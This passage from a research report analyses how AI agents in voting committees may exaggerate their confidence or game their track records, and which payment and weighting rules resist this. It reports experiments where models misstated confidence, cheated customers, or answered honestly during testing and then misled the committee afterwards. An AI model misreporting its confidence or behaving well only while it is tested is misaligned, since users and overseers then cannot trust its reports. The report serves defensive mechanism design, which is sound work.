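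- A charge for displacing others: a selected agent pays for the value that the other agents lose by its presence, calculated from their reports. In return, it earns the value of its own contribution if an audit finds it good.
- A proper score: the system adds a Brier score for the agent's stated confidence, also based on the audits.

Suppose there is one place, agent A believes its contribution has a 50% chance of being good, and agent B reports 60%. If A claims just over 60%, it takes B's place. A can expect to gain 0.5 from its contribution, but it loses 0.6 for displacing B and another 0.01 on the Brier score, for a net loss of 0.11. Under the simpler compensated score, the same exaggeration would lower A's expected score by only 0.01.

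The charge alone would not produce accurate reports. A would earn the same from any claim below 60%, because B would keep the place. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an agent whose belief is 16.5% could report anything from 1% to 36% without changing its expected payment. The proper score makes 16.5% the agent's single best report.

They compared the methods using the tool that listed expected payoffs:

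| Payment rule | Average distance between report and belief | Eligible agents that crossed the cut-off | Same selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both remedies removed nearly all the exaggeration, but the simpler one, the compensated score, more often gave the selection that honest reports would have given. The charge for displacing others in audited pivot scoring is more useful when agents calculate their payoffs imprecisely. In a simulation that added random errors to those calculations, the selection differed from the honest one 18.6% of the time under the compensated score and 11.2% of the time under audited pivot scoring.

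The tool had already calculated the payoffs, though, so a model only had to pick the largest number in a list. Zhou and colleagues did not test either remedy on models without the tool.

Both methods also require the designer to know exactly what influence is worth to each agent. If the true benefit is 1.05 and the system subtracts 1, an agent gains by exaggerating its confidence by up to √0.05, or about 22 percentage points, under the compensated score with η = 1. When there is one place and agents are charged for displacing others, the limit is about 5 points. In the simulations, a 5% error in the estimated benefit cut the share of selections that matched those made under honest reporting from 100% to about 15% with the compensated score and 46.5% with audited pivot scoring.

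Rare audits make the payments erratic. With a 10% audit rate and six agents, more than half of all rounds had no audit, and the payments varied 15 to 30 times as much as with full audits. The theory assumes that agents don't mind this risk, care only about the current round and don't collude. It also takes their answers as fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent that changes its answer to win a place. The system also can't cancel a benefit it doesn't control, such as the publicity a developer gets when its agent is chosen.

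### Allowing for exaggeration in the approval bar

A designer who can't change the payments may be able to raise the approval bar instead. Lovén and Tarkoma study an agent whose confidence report earns a proper score and also decides whether it gets permission to act. They prove that any approval rule that separates good candidates from bad ones perfectly must give some agents a reason to misreport, whichever strictly proper score the designer uses. But the exaggeration is predictable. Under the Brier score, a designer who wants to approve every agent with a true chance of at least p should set the bar at

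p + √(b/η).

If p is 40% and b/η is 0.09, the bar for approval should be 70%. An agent with a 40% chance has to exaggerate by 30 points to reach it, which is just worthwhile. An agent with a lower chance would have to exaggerate by more, which isn't. As a result, all the agents that deserve approval get it, and no others do.

However, all agents with a true chance between 40% and 70% then report exactly 70%, so their reports are no use for setting weights. The method also fails if the benefit is so large that the bar would exceed 100%, as it would have in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where b/η was 1. Finally, it assumes a fixed bar, while in a committee the bar usually depends on what the other agents claim.

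### Can reputation keep agents honest?

A user who can't design the agent's payments may still stop using an agent that proves unreliable. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study whether that threat is enough. In each round of their model:

1. The agent privately learns whether its chance of completing a task is high or low.
2. It reports "high" or "low" to the user.
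3. The user either pays the agent a fee to do the task or does it without the agent, which always succeeds but takes effort.
4. If the agent does the task, the user sees whether it succeeded and revises two beliefs: how able the agent is and how likely it is to be honest.

Arghal and colleagues study a two-round game in which some agents always report honestly and strategic ones try to earn as many fees as possible. They prove that honest reporting by the strategic agents is not an equilibrium. If the user expected every agent to be honest, the user would attribute a failure after a "high" report to bad luck. A strategic agent would then exaggerate, because doing so wouldn't damage its reputation for honesty.

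How much an agent exaggerates its confidence depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it always claims "high". If one failure would end that trust, it always claims "high" only when the current fee matters enough compared with the next one, and otherwise exaggerates some of the time. An agent can also benefit from claiming "low" on an easy task, but only if the user thinks most agents are dishonest.

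Arghal and colleagues then tested one model, gpt-oss-120b, as the agent. They told it whether its chance of success was 85% (an easy task) or 15% (a hard one), so it couldn't misjudge its competence. Across 3,999 reports, it claimed 85% on 56% of the hard tasks and 98.3% of the easy ones. Where always claiming 85% was the only equilibrium, it made that claim on about 72% of hard tasks. It seems to have underestimated how readily the user would hire it.

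The rate of exaggeration depended strongly on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 56% to 86% across the five versions compared. The main results use the version with the lowest rate. All of these rates come from one model, so they are weak evidence of how common such exaggeration is among models in general.

In a second test, the model judged its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. It answered each question once normally and once as a player in the game.

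| | Asked normally | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |

Overconfidence doubled, more because accuracy fell than because the model stated higher confidence. Arghal and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt but could not establish why accuracy fell. The last row matters more for a committee because it shows that the model's confidence became a much poorer guide to which answers were right.

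They estimated the harm by putting the reporting rates from the first test into their model. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what an honest agent would have added. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agent exaggerated would still suffer 71% of that loss. If half the tasks were hard, a claim of 85% would be right about 60% of the time at the measured rates. A designer could correct the figure to 60% but still couldn't tell which claims came from hard tasks. The 68% is a calculation rather than an observed loss, and it assumes that strategic agents always claim "high" in the second round.

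A committee may be able to monitor its agents better than this user can. Once it learns the right answer to a yes-or-no question, it can check every agent that voted, including those with little influence. It also sees many more than two rounds. Lovén and Tarkoma note that the number of results needed to detect an exaggeration of size Δ is proportional to 1/Δ², so detecting a one-point exaggeration takes about 100 times as many results as detecting a ten-point one.

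### Do rewards in a prompt govern what a model does?

The agents in these tests knew about their payoffs because the researchers described them in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues also told the model that it was "strategic" and that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The experiments show that models can misreport when someone gives them a reason to. They don't show that models would do so on an ordinary committee, or that adding a proper score to a prompt would make a deployed model honest.

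Models often respond weakly to being told how their answers will be scored. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, that a right answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. Yet the size of the penalty barely changed how often the models answered or how confident they said they were.

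Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that the wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the reward did. The experiment told twelve versions of small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

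Larger models seem to respond more to confidence thresholds. Moon cites a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives evidence that a model's internal confidence influences whether it answers.

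Experiments with other kinds of incentives also gave mixed results. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents mostly reported their preferences truthfully under rules that made lying pointless. Under one rule that rewarded lying, many lied successfully, while under another their lies often left them worse off. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 agents selling expert services did not set the prices economic theory predicts, but often cheated customers they dealt with repeatedly.

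Training probably matters more than any reward described in a prompt. If developers keep the versions of an agent that win the most influence, they may select for exaggeration even if no prompt mentions a payoff. None of these experiments trained agents to compete for influence, so the size of that effect is unknown. Training can also fail to teach the intended rule. Moon trained a seven-billion-parameter model to follow certain thresholds, but the model did not consistently follow new ones.

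### The case for ignoring stated confidence

A designer can remove the incentive to exaggerate confidence by basing weights only on test results in each field. This would lose little accuracy in the five-agent committee, where adjusting the medical agent's weight to its confidence on each question added only 0.2 points.

The committee loses more accuracy by excluding outsiders when they know some of the answers, since letting them vote only on those questions raised its accuracy from 90% to 93.9%. But if they claim to know every answer and the committee believes them, all votes are equal again and accuracy falls to 78.6%. Relying on their claims is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that they all exaggerate like this is below about 25%.

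Wang and colleagues also show that stated confidence can be useful even when models don't act on it. They used a program to withhold any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. But withholding every answer would have scored 0, so the confidence values were still not good enough to justify answering.

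The designer can also measure confidence without asking the agent for a figure. Moon showed each model its own answer and recorded the probability it gave to the option that the answer was correct. When Moon calibrated the method on questions from the same test, a 50% threshold on this probability did better than letting the models decide when to abstain. But when Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse at a 75% threshold. The method makes it harder for an agent to exaggerate in words, but it needs test questions that resemble the committee's real work.

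## How can an agent's track record be gamed, and which rules resist it?

Weighting votes by test results removes the reward for claiming high confidence, but an agent or its developer can also manipulate the results. A record predicts future accuracy only if the agent earned it on similar questions and still behaves the same way.

### Easy questions and leaked questions

An agent that can choose its test questions can earn a perfect record. Suppose, as before, that an outsider knows the answer to 20% of medical questions and guesses on the rest. On a test of 100 questions, it answers only the 20 it knows. With the usual smoothing, its weight is ln 21 = 3.04, more than the medical agent's 2.197. That weight is fair if the outsider also abstains from later votes when it doesn't know the answer, but far too high if it votes on everything.

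The designer can prevent this by choosing the questions and counting each skipped one as half right, which is what a guess would earn on average. The outsider then scores 20 + 40 = 60 out of 100, and its weight falls to about 0.4. Comparing agents only on questions they all answered also helps, because an easy question that everyone gets right gives nobody an advantage.

A developer who obtains the test questions can train an agent on them. If the agent memorises half the answers and gets 60% of the rest right, it scores 80%, and its weight rises from 0.41 to 1.39. Even without a leak, a developer can get a high score by entering many versions of an agent. If 20 versions that are each right 60% of the time take the same 20-question test, and their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one scores 80% or more. The designer should therefore keep the questions secret and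 retest the best version on new ones, because a lucky agent's score will usually fall back towards 60%.

### Trust earned in another domain

An agent can also build a good record in its own field and use it in another. If 80% of the chemistry agent's past questions were about chemistry, its overall accuracy is 84%, which gives it a weight of 1.66. A medical agent whose questions came equally from all five fields has an overall accuracy of 66% and a weight of 0.66. The chemistry agent would outweigh the medical agent on medical questions.

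*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes CRT, a system that decides which claim to keep when agents write contradictory claims to a shared memory. CRT gives each agent a separate trust score in each domain. The score is the agent's share of correct claims in that domain, counting only claims that an outside source has settled as right or wrong. Every agent starts at 0.5 in a new domain, however well it has done elsewhere. If an agent stops contributing, its score moves halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days.

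For high-stakes decisions, CRT uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval instead of an agent's raw success rate. A record of five out of five then counts as 57%, and 90 out of 100 counts as 83%, so an agent gains little trust from a short lucky run.

CRT scores each claim by averaging the agent's trust score, the strength of the evidence and how recent the claim is. It ignores the agent's stated confidence. A relevant database record scores 0.90 as evidence, and an unsupported claim scores 0.30. If two claims are equally recent, a claim backed by a database record from an agent with a trust score of 0.6 scores 0.10 higher than an unsupported claim from an agent with a trust score of 0.9.

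Recency is a weak point in this formula. By default, a claim loses 0.167 points in its first day, which is more than the 0.133-point advantage of a 0.9 trust score over a 0.5 score. An agent could therefore win some conflicts just by writing last. CRT limits this by freezing an entry if its value keeps switching back and forth.

Jlassi and colleagues compared CRT with a rule that always keeps the latest claim. On a synthetic benchmark, CRT wrongly rejected an available right answer in 12.7% of decisions, compared with 23.3% for the simpler rule. However, CRT decided only 57.7% of cases, while the simpler rule decided 96.6%. Trust scores contributed to CRT's accuracy on the decided cases, which fell from 69.2% to 63.2% when every agent had the same trust. The benchmark contains conflicting claims but no agents trying to manipulate their trust scores, so it doesn't test resistance to gaming.

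If agents have a separate record for each domain, someone other than the agent also needs to decide which domain a question belongs to. Otherwise a chemistry agent could label a medical question as chemistry and keep its high weight.

### Good behaviour until a vote matters

An agent might answer 1,000 minor questions honestly and then mislead the committee on one that decides a large payment. That one wrong answer barely lowers its average. Even immediate removal may not deter the agent. If each ordinary vote is worth 1 to it and it expects to cast 100 more, it gains by misleading on any vote worth more than 100. The designer can limit this incentive by capping weights or by requiring outside evidence for the largest decisions.

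In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) had three language models judge whether claims were true, and weighted their votes using a test with known answers. Two of the models behaved normally during the test but argued for wrong answers afterwards. Because these two kept the weight they had earned in the test, the weighted committee was right only 17% of the time, compared with 37% for an equal vote.

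Regular retesting reduced the damage. Accuracy rose to 45% when 20% of the test questions came from after the switch, and to 72% when all of them did. A check for changes in the models' error patterns could also detect the switch when 20% of the questions came from after it, but not reliably at 10%.

### The weighted majority algorithm

A committee can also adjust its weights after every question instead of setting them in a separate test. The classic method is Littlestone and Warmuth's, from *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. It works as follows on yes-or-no questions:

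1. Give every agent a weight of 1.
2. On each question, choose the answer with the larger total weight.
3. When the right answer becomes known, multiply the weight of every agent that was wrong by 1 − η, where η is a fixed number between 0 and ½.

If the best of n agents makes m mistakes, the committee makes at most

2(1+η)m + (2 ln n)/η

mistakes. To see why, note that whenever the committee is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer. The total weight therefore shrinks to at most 1 − η/2 of its previous value. After M such mistakes, it is at most n(1 − η/2)ᴹ. The best agent's weight is (1 − η)ᵐ, which can't exceed the total, and solving for M gives the limit.

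The guarantee holds for any sequence of questions, even if the other agents coordinate their mistakes, but it is loose. With five agents and η = 0.1, if the medical agent gets 100 of 1,000 medical questions wrong, the committee makes at most 252 mistakes, while an equal vote would make about 214 on average. In practice, the algorithm would make far fewer than 252, because after about 44 questions the medical agent would typically outweigh the other four combined and decide alone. A randomised version chooses each answer with a probability proportional to the total weight of the agents that back it, which halves the limit to 126 expected mistakes.

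The algorithm is designed to follow the best agent, and it does not combine agents of similar ability well. If one agent is right 90% of the time and another 89%, after 10,000 questions the first has about 38,000 times the weight of the second.

Such extreme weights also make the committee vulnerable to an agent that changes its behaviour. If the medical agent started voting for the wrong answer after 1,000 questions, it would take about 480 more questions for the other four agents to outweigh it. A designer can shorten this period by keeping every agent's weight at or above a set fraction of the largest weight.

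### Why an agent may misreport to gain weight

The same algorithm can use probabilities, in which case it reduces an agent's weight more for larger errors. If the error is the distance between the reported probability and the result (0 or 1), agents have a reason to exaggerate. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of an expert who thinks an event has a 49% chance. An honest report has an expected error of 0.4998, while a report of 0% has an expected error of 0.49, so the expert reports 0%.

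If a second, equally weighted expert is certain that the event will happen, the two honest reports, 49% and 100%, average 74.5%. The selfish reports are 0% and 100%, which average 50%, so the committee is tied. In the worst case, selfish reporting can make the committee's total error four times what the best expert's would have been with honest reports, compared with about twice when the experts are honest.

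Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that experts who want to maximise their expected weight will report honestly if the update multiplies each expert's weight by a proper score, such as one based on the Brier score. This remains true if a group of experts colludes to maximise its combined weight. However, if the designer judges the committee by absolute error, these updates have weaker guarantees than the original algorithm has with honest experts. The best deterministic rule in their paper limits the committee's error to about 3.4 times the best expert's.

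Their model assumes that an agent cares only about its own weight. But an agent's influence depends on its share of the total weight, since doubling every weight changes no decisions. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that experts who want a larger share can gain by misreporting, even under a proper scoring rule. This happens because the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, so each expert's share also depends on how the others scored.

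The problem also affects plain votes. Suppose five agents have equal weights, each mistake halves an agent's weight, and four agents vote "yes". The fifth thinks "yes" has a 55% chance of being right. If it votes "yes" too, its share of the total weight stays at 20% whatever happens. If it votes "no", its share falls to 11.1% if it is wrong and rises to 33.3% if it is right, for an average of 21.1%. So the agent gains influence, on average, by voting for the answer it thinks is less likely.

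### Updates that restore honesty

Freeman and colleagues solve this problem by comparing each agent's loss with the committee's average:

new share = old share × [1 − η(agent's loss − average loss)].

The average weights each agent's loss by its current share, so the new shares add up to 1 without rescaling. In the example above, with η = 0.5 and a loss of 1 for each wrong vote, voting "no" gives the fifth agent a share of 12% if the vote is wrong and 28% if it is right. Its expected share is 19.2%, less than the 20% it keeps by voting honestly.

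This works because the new share is linear in the agent's loss. As *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains, an agent then maximizes its expected share by minimizing its expected loss. If the loss comes from a proper score, honest reporting minimizes the expected loss.

With K agents and T questions, the total expected loss is at most 2√(T ln K) more than the best agent's. For five agents and 1,000 questions, that is about 80 if the largest possible loss on one question is 1. Freeman and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of 267 American football games, and it did almost as well as a standard multiplicative update. Both did worse than Hedge, an older algorithm that has a stronger guarantee for squared errors but doesn't ensure honesty. The forecasts were already on record, so the test couldn't show whether the method makes forecasters more honest.

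The linear update ensures honesty only if an agent cares only about its share on the next question. An agent that plans further ahead may still gain by misreporting. In *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) developed the first method that removes this incentive and whose loss per question still approaches the best agent's.

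Before each new question, the method picks one agent at random for each earlier question and gives it a penalty point with a probability between 50% and 75%, depending on the agent's loss on that question. The committee then follows the agent with the fewest points. Misreporting on any question raises an agent's expected loss on it, which lowers the agent's chance of being followed later.

The method relies on chance and follows only one agent at a time. It also assumes that each agent treats its beliefs about different questions as independent. In Freeman and colleagues' football data, a closely related method did worse than the linear update, especially with many forecasters. In their examples, agents gained very little by planning ahead under the linear update, so Freeman and colleagues recommend that update even for agents that care about the future.

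### Stakes that make copies pointless

The linear update comes from betting schemes in which forecasters put money behind their predictions. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, propose a scheme that pays each participant

stake × (1 + participant's score − average score),

where the scores come from a proper scoring rule and the average is weighted by stakes. The payments add up to the total staked, so the organiser needs no money of its own.

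Suppose five agents each stake 10 on a medical question. The medical agent assigns 90% probability to the right answer and the other four assign it 60%, so their Brier scores are 0.99 and 0.84. The average score is 0.87, so the medical agent receives 11.20 and the others receive 9.70 each. If one of the four splits its stake equally among ten copies, each copy receives 0.97, and the total is still 9.70.

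This protection works only if the copies share one stake. Lambert, Langford and colleagues point out in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (2014) that earlier schemes in which everyone had the same stake encouraged people to enter under several names. The linear update has the same weakness if every newcomer gets an equal starting share. A designer could instead make copies from one developer divide a single share.

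Participants in these schemes can lose money, and the guarantee of honesty assumes they don't mind risk. Stakes also reflect wealth, so a rich agent can have more influence than a competent one.

The rewards don't always go to the best-informed participants either. Chen, Devanur and colleagues observe in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that a participant can make a guaranteed profit when others disagree. If two agents with stakes of 10 report 20% and 80%, a third with the same stake can report 50% and earn 0.60 whatever the outcome. Under the linear update, an agent could gain weight in the same way without knowing anything about the question.

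### When only the top scorer gains

Some systems give the whole reward to the most accurate agent, for example by deploying only the top agent on a leaderboard. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how this encourages extreme forecasts. Suppose one agent estimates that an event has an 80% chance and another reports 90%. If the first agent reports 80%, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by its own estimate it has a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 95% instead raises that chance to 80%, because it then wins whenever the event happens.

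People respond to such incentives. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results described modelling both the games and the other competitors' likely forecasts, then searching for the submission most likely to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a single prize can always make honesty strictly the best policy unless it uses chance. In their solution, each event has a lottery in which forecaster i wins with probability

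1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − average score of the others).

The scores run from 0 to 1 and come from a proper scoring rule, so an honest forecast gives the best chance of winning. When there are several events, the competition runs a lottery for each and gives the prize to the forecaster who wins the most lotteries. Honest forecasting is then the best strategy if forecasters believe the events are independent.

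The lotteries make it much slower to identify the best forecaster. If all five agents report calibrated probabilities on medical questions, the medical agent has a 23% chance of winning each lottery and each outsider has a 19.25% chance. The medical agent wins the prize about 45% of the time after 100 questions and 90% after 1,000. If everyone reported honestly, comparing total Brier scores would almost always identify the medical agent within 100 questions. A committee can avoid this delay by giving weight to several agents instead of only the top scorer.

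### Counting a misleading vote in reverse

Stan and Napoletano also tested negative log-odds weights with the same three models. These weights reverse the votes of an agent that is usually wrong. In the results below, one or two of the models argued for wrong answers both during the test that set the weights and after it.

| Rule | No misleading model | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
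| Equal votes, leaving out models that fail the test | 72.6% | 75.1% | 66.1% |
| Log-odds weights | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Weights that allow for different error rates on true and false claims | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |

About 25 test questions were enough to set the weights, but their answers had to be known. With two misleading models, the Dawid–Skene method, which uses only the agents' agreement, was right 17.8% of the time because it treated the majority as correct.

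The highest score in the table came with two misleading models. The researchers had given these models the right answers to argue against, so reversing their votes partly recovered those answers. Reversing the votes of a model that is unreliable because it lacks knowledge would help much less.

Discussion also made the results worse. Stan and Napoletano found that, with two misleading models, log-odds weighting gave the right answer 93.3% of the time using votes cast before discussion and 73.4% using votes cast after discussion. The misleading models had led the honest one to change some of its answers.

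Stan and Napoletano leave open what happens if a misleading agent knows how the committee weights its votes. Such an agent could start voting for the right answer, and the committee would count its vote for the wrong one.

To calculate the damage in the five-agent committee, suppose one outsider knows the answer to 90% of medical questions, is mistaken about the rest, and always votes against what it believes. Its votes are then right 10% of the time, so it gets a weight of −2.197. The other three outsiders are right 60% of the time.

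| Weight on the misleading agent | It keeps voting for the answer it thinks is wrong | It starts voting for the answer it thinks is right |
|---|---|---|
| −2.197 | 92.7% | 62.1% |
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Reversing the votes of an agent that is usually wrong gains 2.7 percentage points if the agent continues as before but loses 27.9 if it switches to being usually right. Reversal is worthwhile only if the chance of a switch is below about 9%. Updating the weight faster would limit the damage but not prevent it. If each new answer counts for 4% of the agent's running average, its negative weight would take about 17 questions to return to zero, and the agent could then switch again.

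If a well-informed agent is trying to mislead the committee and can see its weight before each vote, zero is the only safe weight. It can push the committee toward the wrong answer by voting for that answer when its weight is positive and for the right answer when its weight is negative. Negative weights are better suited to agents with a stable fault, such as a model that consistently misreads a certain kind of question.

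### Equal votes as a defence

Equal votes remove the reward for manipulating a track record, because no test result can give an agent more than one vote. They also limit the harm that a trusted specialist can do. The table shows the five-agent committee's accuracy on medical questions when one agent always votes for the wrong answer, before the weights change in response.

| Agent that always votes for the wrong answer | Equal votes | Medical agent has weight 3, others 1 | Log-odds weights |
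|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| One outsider | 60.5% | 84.2% | 90.0% |
| The medical agent | 47.5% | 13.0% | 0% |

Equal votes give by far the best protection against a hostile medical agent, but by far the worst against a hostile outsider. If only the medical agent might be hostile, equal votes are more accurate than log-odds weights only when its chance of being hostile on a given question is above about 19%. In tests by Pappu and colleagues, a saboteur harmed equal-vote teams less than these figures suggest, but its answers were obviously bad.

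Equal votes also give more influence to anyone who can enter more agents. Six copies of one agent can outvote the five original members on every question without passing any test. Under smoothed log-odds weights, the six copies would have no influence until they built up records. Someone could still build a record for each copy, so weights only delay this attack unless the copies have to share one weight. A committee with equal votes needs a similar limit from the start, such as one vote for each developer or base model.
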